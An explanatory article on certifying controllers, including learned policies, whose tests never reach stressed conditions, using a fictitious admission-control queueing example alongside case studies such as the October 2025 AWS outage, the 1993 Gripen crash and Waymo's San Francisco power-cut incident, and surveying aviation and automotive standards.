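# Certifying controllers whose tests never reach stressed conditions

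## What it means to certify a controller, and where a stressed regime begins

A controller is a rule that reads measurements of a system and chooses actions on it. Examples include a thermostat and the software that decides how fast a computer sends data into a network or how far a car turns its wheels. Engineers write some controllers by hand. Others are learned policies, which a training program adjusts over many trials, usually simulated, until they score well. To certify a controller is to state how it will behave in service and give reasons that others can check. Those reasons come largely from tests, which mostly run under ordinary conditions because these are easy to produce and make up nearly all of a system's working life. But the failures that matter often happen when load is high and the system is close to one of its limits. An approval can therefore rest on a long record of successful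 tests that includes none under those conditions.

Controllers are harder to test than, say, a program that labels photographs, because their actions change their later inputs. Engineers call this a closed loop. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes it for congestion control, the task of deciding how fast to send data. The controller's current action alters the queues and packet loss in the network, and these shape its later observations. A recording of last month's traffic is therefore a poor test, because it reflects the queues that last month's controller produced, and a different controller would have produced different ones. The tester has to run the controller and the system together, in reality or in simulation, and judge how they behave over time.

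### A service with room for 100 requests a second

The following example and its numbers are fictitious. An online service can process 100 requests a second. A learned admission controller in front of it reads the arrival rate, the queue length and recent response times, then decides what share of incoming requests to admit and rejects the rest. An hour counts as failed if the mean response time of the admitted requests exceeds 0.5 seconds. An hour is stressed if 95 or more requests a second arrive, which happens in one hour in 10,000, or about once in fourteen months of continuous running. The test record consists of 3,000 simulated hours, of which none was stressed and none failed.

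Queueing theory gives a simple formula for how long a request spends in such a service, waiting time and processing time together:

mean response time = 1 / (capacity − admitted rate)

Both rates are in requests per second, and the answer is in seconds. The formula assumes a single server and random arrivals, meaning that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate. It also assumes exponential service times, which means that most requests are quick, a few are long, and the time already spent on a request doesn't help predict how much remains. It further assumes a steady state, in which the queue has run at the same rates long enough for its averages to settle.

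| Admitted per second | Mean response time | Average number of requests in the service |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 1 |
| 90 | 100 ms | 9 |
| 95 | 200 ms | 19 |
| 98 | 500 ms | 49 |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 |

Increasing the load from 50 to 90 requests a second adds 80 milliseconds to the response time, and increasing it from 90 to 99 adds another 900. A straight line fitted to measurements up to 90 would badly underestimate the response time at 99.

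Stress begins at 95 arriving requests a second, while failure requires admitting more than 98. If 96 arrive, the controller can admit them all and the hour still passes, at 250 milliseconds. If 120 arrive, it has to turn away at least 22 a second, which it never had to do in the 3,000 hours. The failure rule also doesn't count refusals, so a controller that turned away every request would never fail an hour. A sensible certificate would therefore need a further claim about how many requests get served.

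The formula illustrates the problem but does not predict how a real service will behave. Real traffic comes in bursts. At 100 admitted requests a second or more, there is no steady state; at 101, the backlog grows by one request a second, on average, for as long as the overload lasts. The formula also assumes a constant admitted rate, whereas the controller changes that rate in response to the queue.

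### Claim, conditions, evidence, confidence

A certificate has four parts: a claim about the controller's behaviour, the conditions under which the claim holds, the evidence for it, and the confidence the evidence justifies. These parts follow the international standard for assurance cases, the documents in which engineers argue that a system is safe or reliable. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) defines an assurance case as an auditable argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence, in a given context, and requires the argument to establish the claim only to a specified level of validity and confidence. The companion vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), adds that assurance is always about a claim. On that view, calling a controller certified is incomplete without stating what is claimed about it.

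A certificate's conditions deserve as much care as its claim. One certificate for the admission controller might state that in hours when fewer than 95 requests a second arrive, the mean response time seldom exceeds 0.5 seconds. Another might make the same claim for all hours. Both cite the same 3,000 simulated hours. Statistics can address how often the mean exceeds 0.5 seconds, and with what confidence, but the broader certificate also covers a regime from which it has no observations. The 2022 standard lists several places where doubt can enter an argument, including the inference from evidence to claim, the scope of the context, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence. Here the evidence may be trustworthy, but it is not relevant to the broader certificate's claim about hours with 95 or more requests a second.

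A controller's operating domain is the stated set of conditions for which it is approved. The nominal distribution gives the expected probability of each condition in service; in the example, stressed hours have a probability of one in 10,000. Some designs build the conditions into the running software. In *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (2026), a checking layer sits between a controller that proposes actions and the network that carries them out. The layer labels each time step as certified or uncertified, and the safety guarantee covers only the certified steps. A paper certificate cannot label steps as the service runs, so whoever runs the service has to know which conditions the certificate covers. The 2022 standard therefore expects operating documents and training to include the limits of an assurance case.

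### Finding a failure, estimating its probability, proving its absence

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem in notation that applies to any controller. A disturbance x is what the surroundings do over time; for the service, it is the sequence of arrivals over an hour. A function f turns x into a trajectory, the series of states the closed loop passes through. A safety property ψ classifies each trajectory as acceptable or a failure. In one of the survey's examples, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time.

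Falsification is the search for a single x whose trajectory f(x) violates ψ. For example, one simulated hour in which the controller admits 99 requests per second and response times average one second disproves the claim that no hour fails, but it does not show how often such hours occur. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because the failures may lie among the values of x that were not tested.

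To estimate the probability of failure, a tester also needs p(x), a model of how likely each disturbance is. The failure probability is then the chance that an x drawn from p leads to a violation:

P(fail) = P( f(x) violates ψ ), with x drawn from p

If the admission controller fails in every stressed hour and in no other, its failure probability is one in 10,000. If it never fails, the probability is zero. The record of 3,000 unstressed hours would be the same in either case.

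A proof of absence has to show that f(x) satisfies ψ for every x in a stated set, including those nobody ran. This is formal verification, which Corso and colleagues leave out of their survey. It requires a mathematical model of the system's internals and has to consider every possible execution, and they note that it scales poorly. Analysts can verify some properties of a small neural network from its weights, but networks with millions of parameters are generally too large. Hè and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learned congestion control, where a proof would have to cover the neural network, the operating system's timing of packets, the queues and the changing links over hundreds of round trips. A successful proof holds for the model, and the real system may differ from it. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also separates sampling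 methods, which find failures and estimate their probability, from formal methods.

In practice, according to Corso and colleagues, people consider a system safe if its estimated failure probability is below some threshold, or if they have found no failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances. Whether exploration is adequate depends on which conditions it covers as well as how long it lasts. Three thousand hours of testing is four months of simulated service, but it may include no stressed conditions.

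### Limits inside the system

A stressed regime is a range of conditions near or beyond a limit of capacity, actuation or timing, in which the system responds differently from usual. The example sets the boundary at 95 arrivals a second, which is convenient because arrivals are easy to count, but the actual limit depends on the system. If a fault cut the service's capacity to 81 requests a second, an ordinary load of 80 arrivals a second, all admitted, would have a mean response time of one second. The service would fail without being classed as stressed, because arrivals would still be below 95. Wherever capacity varies, a better measure would be spare capacity, the gap between what the service can process and what it has admitted. Capacity in the example stays at 100 requests a second, so counting arrivals is enough.

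Outside demand plays almost no part in some steering failures. *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) tests controllers on simulated cars that start up to 0.4 metres off their path and up to 0.10 radians off their heading. It runs five separately trained copies of a learned controller from 25 such starting positions, for a total of 125 runs of 20 seconds each. Two conventional controllers kept the car within a metre of the path in all 125. The learned controller failed in three, at the very edge of its training conditions, with its steering command stuck at the actuator's limit. Engineers call this saturation, meaning that an actuator or resource has reached its limit and cannot respond any further. A hybrid that blended the learned command with a conventional one failed in the same three runs because the conventional part contributed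 only about 8% of the steering. An average over the 125 runs would have made both the learned controller and the hybrid look very good.

Stress can also come from a system's own backlog of work. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* records that an outage at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services in October 2025 began with database errors between 11:48 pm and 2:40 am. The program that manages Amazon's physical servers keeps a lease on each of them and renews it through that database, and thousands of leases expired while the database was failing. According to Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage*, a software vendor's retelling, the program then tried to re-establish all of them, but the backlog was so large that it made no progress. Engineers had to hold back incoming work and restart many of the program's machines at around 5:28 am. On this account, the program could have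 been overloaded without customers sending more requests than usual, and it was still overloaded nearly three hours after the database recovered.

The blackout that cut off mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had many interacting factors, according to the expert panel's report as summarised in Science Media Centre's *Final blackout report by European operators*. They included oscillations, deficiencies in voltage control and generators that disconnected; voltage rose rapidly and more generators dropped out in a cascade. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators that published the report, called the event the first of its kind, and ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) explains that no earlier blackout had come from overvoltage. Voltage has to stay between a lower and an upper limit, and stress tests compiled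 from past blackouts would not have covered the upper limit.

Serious failures can also occur outside stressed regimes. Hè and colleagues tested Sage, a learned congestion controller, on a link with plenty of bandwidth and occasional packet loss. Sage cut its sending rate sharply in response to the losses, even though the link was nowhere near full. Its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a conventional controller, under the same conditions. A certificate that covers high load requires testing at high load, but those tests would not have found this failure.

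### Benign tests and changed conditions

A controller with a clean test record can fail in service because conditions changed after testing, or because the tests left out conditions that everyone expected. People often attribute both kinds of failure to changed conditions. A benign input is a test input that keeps the system within ordinary conditions, and a record made up entirely of benign inputs is defective from the day it is completed, even if service conditions never change. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which testers gathered the evidence and those the controller meets in service. Strictly, that definition also covers some benign test sets, so it is useful to ask whether the description of service was already wrong when the tests ran or became wrong later.

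The 3,000 hours in the example are benign because they include no stressed hours, although the nominal distribution correctly puts those at one in 10,000. A different problem would arise if the testers had run plenty of stressed hours and estimated the failure probability well, but the service then attracted so many customers that one hour in 100 was stressed. The estimate would then be out of date even though the tests had been sound. More testing before approval would have fixed the first problem, but it could not have fixed the second unless somebody had foreseen the growth.

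*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a controller whose original tests were too narrow. Its reported score was 90.11%, but it fell to 18.7% when an independent validation varied the initial state, the weather and certain threshold settings. Adding a requirement that the vehicle be able to recover lowered the score to 16.9%. That last drop comes from a change in the claim, not in the conditions, which is a good reason to record claims and conditions separately. The developers had refined the controller with feedback from a single operating point, and a test that reuses the training conditions cannot detect that weakness. The size of the overall drop is hard to explain away, although the validation took place in simulation, so 16.9% does not measure real driving either.

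Benign tests can also hide the difference between a good design and a bad one. In the packet-network experiments, the checking layer had little effect on delay or throughput when the proposing controller was harmless. Its benefit appeared when an adversarial controller starved part of the traffic. A buyer who compared designs with and without the layer on harmless proposals alone would have seen little reason to include it.

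In power grids, a controller can itself change the operating conditions. Grid operators check that the network would survive the loss of any one component. Because there are many components, a quick approximate model can score each possible loss, and the operator skips the full check for those that score as safe. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) examines how a threshold calibrated on historical data performs after a learned controller moves the grid into a more stressed regime, where the same score corresponds to a higher true probability of an overload. The tolerated rate of violations among the skipped cases was 15%. As load rose, the actual rate exceeded this limit on two of the three test grids, even with a threshold that adapted over time. On the third, the approximate model could still separate safe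 cases from unsafe ones, and the rate stayed within the limit. In a closed loop, installing a new controller can be enough to make the old evidence unrepresentative, without any outside event.

A certificate can cover some changes if they are specified in advance. The one in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) applies to one fixed controller and covers a specified family of shifts in how often each operating context occurs, but not arbitrary changes. A similar certificate for the admission controller might allow stressed hours to become a hundred times more common, but it would first require some evidence about what the controller does in a stressed hour.

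## Why a controller that passes at ordinary load can fail at high load

A controller that works at 80 requests a second may behave differently at 96, for at least six reasons. Only one of them, extrapolation beyond the training data, is specific to learned controllers. The others apply equally to controllers that engineers write by hand, and some of the best-documented failures involve hand-written controllers.

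### The same correction has a larger effect

In the example service, the response time climbs more steeply as the admitted rate approaches capacity. Differentiating the earlier formula gives the slope:

extra response time per extra request a second = 1 / (capacity − admitted rate)²

The slope is 0.4 milliseconds at 50 admitted requests a second and 40 milliseconds at 95, so the same correction has 100 times as much effect at 95.

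Suppose that once a minute the controller compares the mean response time with a target, and changes the admitted rate by 5 requests a second for every 10 milliseconds of error. Near 50 requests a second, this works smoothly. If the rate is one request a second too high, the response time is 0.4 milliseconds over target and the controller cuts the rate by 0.2, then by a little less the next minute, until the error has gone. With a target of 200 milliseconds, which corresponds to 95 requests a second, a drift up to 96 raises the response time to 250 milliseconds, so the controller cuts the rate by 25, to 71. At 71 the response time is only 34 milliseconds, so the controller adds 83, which takes the rate far beyond capacity if enough requests are arriving. It would go on swinging between admitting too few and too many.

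For small errors, each step multiplies the error by 1 − K × slope, where K is the strength of the correction. The error shrinks if K × slope is between 0 and 2. Above 2, it grows and changes sign at every step. With the correction above, K × slope passes 2 at about 84 requests a second, so ordinary tests would probably expose the problem. A controller that corrected by only 0.4 requests for every 10 milliseconds would stay stable up to about 95.5 requests a second. It could pass all 3,000 hours in the test record and still be unstable in a stressed hour.

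The queue also takes longer to settle near capacity. Under the same assumptions, a standard measure of its settling time is about 0.12 seconds at 50 requests a second and about 16 seconds at 95. A controller that acts every five seconds measures the full effect of its last action at 50 requests a second, but at 95 it acts again before most of the effect has appeared. A learned policy has no explicit K, but near any given load it still changes the admitted rate in response to a small change in its measurements, so the same arithmetic applies.

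### An actuator at its limit

Many controllers keep a running total of past errors, called the integral term, so that a small, persistent error eventually produces a correction. This causes trouble when the actuator is saturated, because the total keeps growing even though the actuator can't do any more.

In the service, the actuator is the share of requests admitted, and its upper limit is 100%. If the target response time is 200 milliseconds and 50 requests arrive each second during a quiet hour, the controller admits all of them and the response time is 20 milliseconds, or 0.18 seconds below target. Each second adds 0.18 to the controller's running total of errors, which favors admitting more requests, and after an hour the total is 648. Then arrivals jump to 120 a second. If the controller admits everything while its total is above zero, the queue grows by 20 requests a second. Once the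 response time exceeds the target, the errors start to reduce the total, but it takes about 81 seconds to reach zero. By then more than 1,600 requests are waiting, and a new one can expect to wait 16 seconds. After ten quiet hours, the total would take over four minutes to reach zero.

A tester could easily miss this by starting the controller afresh and applying the surge at once, because the total then starts at zero and the controller begins refusing requests after about two seconds. The usual remedy, called anti-windup, is to stop adding to the total while the actuator is at its limit.

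Actuators can also have a maximum speed. The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer constantly moves its control surfaces to keep it steady, and the pilot steers with the same surfaces. The Swedish accident investigation board's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (SHK, 1993) reconstructs the crash of a Gripen during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. The control laws were conventional, with a human pilot in the loop.

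As the pilot came out of a slow left turn, he briefly moved the stick fully to the right. The aircraft rolled past level, he corrected, and the control surfaces began to move at their maximum speed. They could no longer keep up with the stick, so his corrections took effect later and later and fed an oscillation. The computer's stabilising commands eventually added to his. About 2.5 seconds after leaving the turn, the aircraft was uncontrollable. He ejected unhurt, and about fifteen people on the ground reported injuries, mostly minor. The warning that the control surfaces had reached their maximum speed came too late to be of use. Engineers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one.

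This failure had already turned up in testing. During simulations of the control software, an engineer had made the aircraft depart from controlled flight with a few full stick movements. A test pilot managed to repeat it, less easily, and judged the margin sufficient. The item was marked "No action" on the grounds that nobody would fly like that. SHK considered the judgement reasonable, although it thought the finding deserved a deeper analysis. SHK's view seems generous, because Saab, the manufacturer, had data showing that pilots flew more gently in the simulator. In comparable landings, one pilot's stick activity measured 24 in flight and 7 in the simulator, and the other two pilots' activity also fell. The simulator had a fixed cabin and simple graphics, and there was no danger. Saab's simulations had also shown that handling deteriorated abruptly. Once the wing surfaces spent more than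 about 2% of a task moving at maximum speed, pilots had to work extremely hard to keep control.

The crashed aircraft was also more than 10% lighter than the test aircraft, and its stick allowed larger roll commands than the one engineers had used to validate the software. The pilot flew with an average angle of 21.7 degrees between the wing and the oncoming air, above the limit of 20. But simulations after the crash produced the same loss of control well below 20 degrees, so obeying the limit might not have prevented it.

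SHK also attributes the February 1989 crash of the first prototype, flown by the same pilot, to flaws in the control system. At the time, the Los Angeles Times article *Prototype Jet's Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project* reported that attention had turned to the computerised steering and that the chief investigator saw no sign of pilot error.

### Late measurements and late decisions

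The computer that runs a controller may also be busy when load is high, so the controller can make the same decisions as before, but too late. Swami (2026), in *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, measured this on a small embedded computer. He ran an image-recognition network once on the computer's graphics processor and once on its general-purpose processor, while other programs occupied the processor, memory, disk and radio links. The deadline was 100 milliseconds, for a control loop that acts ten times a second.

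On the graphics processor, 99% of results arrived within 10.9 milliseconds, compared with 165.1 milliseconds on the general-purpose processor. The outputs hardly changed on either one. Over 107,500 runs, the network's confidence in any class stayed within 0.025 of its value on an idle machine, so both would have passed a test of accuracy.

Swami emphasizes the slowest 1% of runs, but under the combined load even the mean on the general-purpose processor was 104 milliseconds. The same setup averaged 14.5 milliseconds when idle, so a test on an idle machine would have shown a comfortable margin. This is one author's experiment on one board. The two setups also used different software and numerical precision, although he argues that these differences cannot explain such a large gap. The network wasn't controlling anything, so the experiment shows missed deadlines but not how they would have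 affected a closed loop.

Measurements can arrive late even if the computer is fast. The admission controller reads recent response times, but a request only has a response time once it has finished. If 120 requests a second arrive and the controller admits them all, a request that enters one minute into the surge waits about 12 seconds. By the time the controller can read that request's response time, the queue has grown by another 240 requests. Queue length is a better signal here because the controller can read it immediately. At ordinary load the two signals are about equally fresh, so there is little reason to prefer either.

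Late information also started the Amazon outage of October 2025, which involved conventional automation. According to AWS, one program writes plans that list the network addresses of the database service, and three copies of a second program put those plans into effect. Before starting, each copy checks once that its plan is newer than the one in force. This is usually good enough, since the job takes little time. On 19 October one copy was unusually delayed. While it was still working, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, then overwrote the newer plan with its own, and the clean-up deleted that plan because it was so old. The database's main regional address no longer led to any server, and engineers had to repair it by hand because the automation couldn't. AWS doesn't say what caused the original delays, so there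 is no evidence that high load did. But high load often causes long delays, and these would have made the check just as stale.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some services do not recover when a surge ends. The term for this, metastable failure, comes from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021). *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) distinguishes it from ordinary overload by the rate of completed work, which stays low after the external shock has gone.

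*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes three states a system can be in. In a stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from any temporary overload. In a vulnerable state, the system can handle its load, but a disturbance can push it into a metastable state, where some process inside the system keeps it overloaded. Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache of recent answers handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

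Retries are the most common reason the overload persists. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second receives 700. Background work temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests begin to time out, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the capacity returns to 1,000, the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying, even though the service could easily handle the original 700.

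An admission controller offers some protection by refusing excess requests, but refusing also takes work. Suppose that in the example service a refused client tries again every second until the controller lets it in, and that each refusal takes 1% of the work of serving a request. When 2,000 clients are retrying, refusals use up 20 of the 100 units of capacity, which leaves 80. If ordinary load is 80 requests a second, the service can only just keep pace, and any larger crowd of retrying clients will keep growing. A surge of 120 arrivals a second produces such a crowd in a little over a minute, and the overload can then continue after the surge ends.

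The failure rule in the example ignores refusals, so every hour could pass while a growing number of clients got nothing. A simulator that takes its arrivals from a fixed list would also miss the problem, because refused requests are never retried.

Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one at Twitter that they studied from inside the company. Retries sustained more than half of them. At least 4 of 15 major Amazon outages in a decade were metastable failures. Load spikes helped trigger about 35% of the public incidents, while engineering errors such as faulty configurations helped trigger about 45%. These counts don't measure how often such failures occur, because they depend on the researchers' reading of often vague reports and organisations tend to publish only severe incidents. They do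 suggest that a tester who only raises the number of arrivals would miss many of the triggers.

Brooker (2021) welcomes the attention to such problems but objects that the 2021 paper overstates its novelty, because control engineering and operations research have long known about them. The objection is encouraging for a certifier, since it means there are older methods to borrow.

The second stage of the Amazon outage, when the server-management program could not renew its leases even though the database had recovered, fits the pattern closely. AWS explains that each renewal took so long that it timed out before it finished, and the program then put it back in the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am they began to hold back new work and restart machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 am all the leases were back. (Panto's retelling gives 5:28 as the time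 of the restarts themselves.)

In the third stage, the backlog delayed the network settings of newly started servers, and load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began using these servers before their settings had arrived. Health checks failed, although the underlying equipment was sound. The automation withdrew the capacity, restored it when the next check succeeded, and withdrew it again. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which delayed the checks and caused further withdrawals. At 9:36 am engineers turned off automatic withdrawal, and the healthy capacity came back into service. Withdrawing a server that fails its check makes sense when one server is broken, but when the checks are unreliable, it removes capacity just as the service needs it. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove, and tests for the recovery process.

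Ordinary trial and error is unlikely to find the conditions that lead to such a collapse. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) consider this search infeasible without first narrowing the huge range of settings and behaviours. They use queueing models and simulations to predict where a service is vulnerable.

### Conditions outside the training data

Training does not directly constrain how a learned policy behaves in conditions absent from the training data. In the example, suppose that training, like testing, never included a stressed hour. Admitting every request would then always have been the right decision, so a policy that always admits everything would get the same perfect score as one that starts to refuse requests at the right load.

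A policy may also rely on a learned prediction of the response time. A straight line through the values at 50 and 90 requests a second reaches the 0.5-second limit at 290 requests a second, nearly three times what the service can process. Neural networks don't usually extrapolate in straight lines, so a real policy might do better or worse than this, and its accuracy below 90 requests a second gives little indication of which.

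Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, describes how a closed loop can make the problem worse. A controller that chooses the action its model predicts will work best tends to pick actions whose results the model overestimates. Those actions can take the system to less familiar states, where the model is even less reliable. Checking one step ahead doesn't necessarily help. Kang compares this to a drone that flies straight ahead because nothing is immediately in front of it, until it is too close to a tree to turn. Similarly, the system can be in a familiar state from which every available action eventually leads to an unfamiliar one.

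Kang's remedy is a function that estimates, for each state and action, how close the controller can stay to its training data from then on. The controller may take only actions that score well enough. In her experiments on simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and glucose control, this worked better than looking one step ahead. However, the function is itself learned from data, and its errors weaken the guarantee. It also can restrict only the controller's own actions. If 120 requests a second reach the admission controller after it was trained on 90, no action it takes will bring the arrival rate back to the one in its training data.

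Extrapolation can be hard to distinguish from the other mechanisms. The learned steering controller described earlier failed three times at the edge of its training conditions, with its steering at the limit, so unfamiliar inputs, saturation or both could have caused the failures. Retries can also produce unfamiliar inputs. In the example above, a controller trained on fewer than 95 arrivals a second would suddenly read more than 2,000.

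### Many copies and one source of help

A controller can work well on its own and fail when hundreds of copies need the same thing at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, published its account in *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

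Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Occasionally it also sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution in the early days of the service and says they worked well in smaller outages. On that Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and confirmation requests rose sharply, creating a backlog. Some cars waited for answers, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Videos in the press showed cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on.

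City officials were by then asking residents to stay off the roads. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to depots in waves, and resumed service a day later. It has since said that it is giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark signals more decisively, and revising its emergency procedures. By this account, the weak point was a confirmation rule combined with a queue for human help, though learned software may have played a part in the decision to ask. Waymo does not say how many requests there were, how long the answers took or how many cars stopped.

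In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that the delays may have become so bad because requests were poorly sorted and assigned. He has seen this happen at companies in the industry when there are more requests than staff can answer, and he believes it could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. He calls this speculation, and raises the possibility that the power cut disrupted wireless communications. He also notes that images from the day show some robotaxis blocking each other. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult in a system that handles every car separately. Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for help should count as highly automated.

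Other critics focused on regulation. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand some proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures. Both would require companies to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. When the article was published, two California regulators were looking into the outage.

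A test of one vehicle could not have revealed the problem, however long it ran. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. A single test car would get its answer in 30 seconds at every dark signal. If a fleet sends 50 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front, even though each car is doing exactly what it did in the test. If waiting cars then block others, and the blocked cars also ask for help, the number of requests rises further, much as it does with retries.

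The 7,000 crossings are also weaker evidence than they appear to be. We can learn a good deal from them about how one car handles one dark signal, but they amount to a single observation of whether the fleet can get through a citywide power cut, because all the cars shared the same streets and staff on the same day. This is why the proposal to tie permits to fleet size makes sense. A certificate for such a vehicle would have to state how many others may be on the road with it and how many requests for help the staff can answer at once.

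## Stating the claim and measuring which conditions the tests reached

Fleet size and staffing are easy to leave out of a certificate because nobody varies them in a test of one car. A well-written claim makes such gaps easier to notice. It gives the operating domain in measured units, a failure criterion that a program could apply to a log, the tolerated rate of failure and the confidence. For the admission controller it might read:

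> In hours with a steady arrival rate below 95 requests a second, a capacity of 100 and measurements no more than two seconds old, version 7 of the controller lets the mean response time of admitted requests exceed 0.5 seconds in at most one hour in 1,000. The confidence level is 95%.

If the test hours are independent of each other, 3,000 clean ones are just enough to support that rate at that confidence.

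The claim includes the word "steady" because an hourly average can hide a burst. Suppose 120 requests a second arrive for five minutes and 76 a second for the other 55. The average is about 80, well inside the domain, but a controller that admitted everything would have 6,000 requests waiting at the end of the burst, and the mean response time for the hour would be nearly six seconds. A claim that covered bursts would need a limit on arrivals over a shorter period, such as a minute, and tests with bursts.

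Stressed hours also need their own tolerated failure rate. Only one hour in 10,000 is stressed, so a controller that failed in every stressed hour and no other would fail ten times less often than a limit of one hour in 1,000 across all hours allows. If the controller fails in at most one stressed hour in 100, stress adds at most one failed hour in a million overall, but showing that the controller meets this limit requires tests in stressed hours.

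A second claim, to rule out needless refusals, could be that the controller serves at least 90 requests a second whenever at least that many arrive.

Narrowing the operating domain is legitimate if the operator can recognise and avoid the excluded conditions. Weiser does this in *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* for an uncrewed solar aircraft at the German Aerospace Center, which has a 27-metre wingspan and weighs only 136 kilograms. Near the ground, he halved the design gust speed in the European rules for large aircraft, because this aircraft will fly rarely and only under close weather surveillance. It may take off and land only in light turbulence. Weiser acknowledges that these limits rule out many flying days in central Europe. He also left out one fault, an elevator stuck at full deflection, because it would destroy the aircraft immediately. Good weather forecasts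 can keep the aircraft away from strong gusts, but they can't prevent a stuck elevator, so a certificate should list that exclusion as a remaining risk.

### Which conditions to record

The mechanisms that make controllers fail at high load suggest logging at least seven variables in every test, because arrival rate alone does not describe stress.

| Variable | Measurement in the example | Why it matters |
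|---|---|---|
| Demand | Requests arriving per second | Response time rises steeply near capacity |
| Rate of change of demand | Change in arrivals per minute | A sudden surge can outrun the controller's corrections |
| Queue length | Requests waiting | A backlog can outlast the surge that caused it |
| Time at an actuator limit | Seconds with the admitted share at 0% or 100% | A running total of errors can keep growing |
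| Telemetry delay | Age of each measurement when the controller uses it | The controller may respond to conditions that have passed |
| Simultaneous faults | Number and type | A fault can cut capacity while demand is high |
| Time since the last overload | Minutes | Clients may still be retrying |

A tester can usually set demand, its rate of change, delays and faults. Queue length and time spent at a limit depend partly on what the controller does, so the tester has to measure them during the run. If controllers share staff, roads or equipment, the list of conditions should also include the number of copies running at once.

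### What rules and standards require

None of the main rules and standards for learned controllers specifies how many stressed tests to run, and several are still drafts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed material. In a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants in early discussions where the boundaries of the operating domain lie and whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". These questions are not legal requirements.

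The second issue of EASA's guidance, a concept paper from March 2024, has separate terms for the operating domain of a whole system and that of its learned component. Applicants have to show that their data represent the domain and that their verification is complete across its dimensions. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds systems that operate with little or no human intervention and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many learned controllers. The consultation ended on 12 August.

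Binding rules are further off. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Applicants must still do much of the translation into tests themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system's operation into requirements for the learned part. This is a serious gap for a completeness claim because the applicant chooses the dimensions on which completeness is measured.

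The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, but it doesn't explain how to show compliance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported in July 2026 that both agencies were still developing guidance. Conventional aviation certification already covers equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, but the open problem is how to handle rare conditions that differ from a model's training data.

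Industry has been working on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that builds AI systems for engineering, describes the standard as still in development. Until it is published, applicants have to agree their methods with the regulator case by case.

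ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a fault, when a function works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Failures under stress fit this description well. If the admission controller lets in 99 requests a second because it never learned to refuse any, no part of it has malfunctioned. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must reduce the hazardous ones, known and unknown, to an acceptable level, but largely decides what level is acceptable and how much testing would show it.

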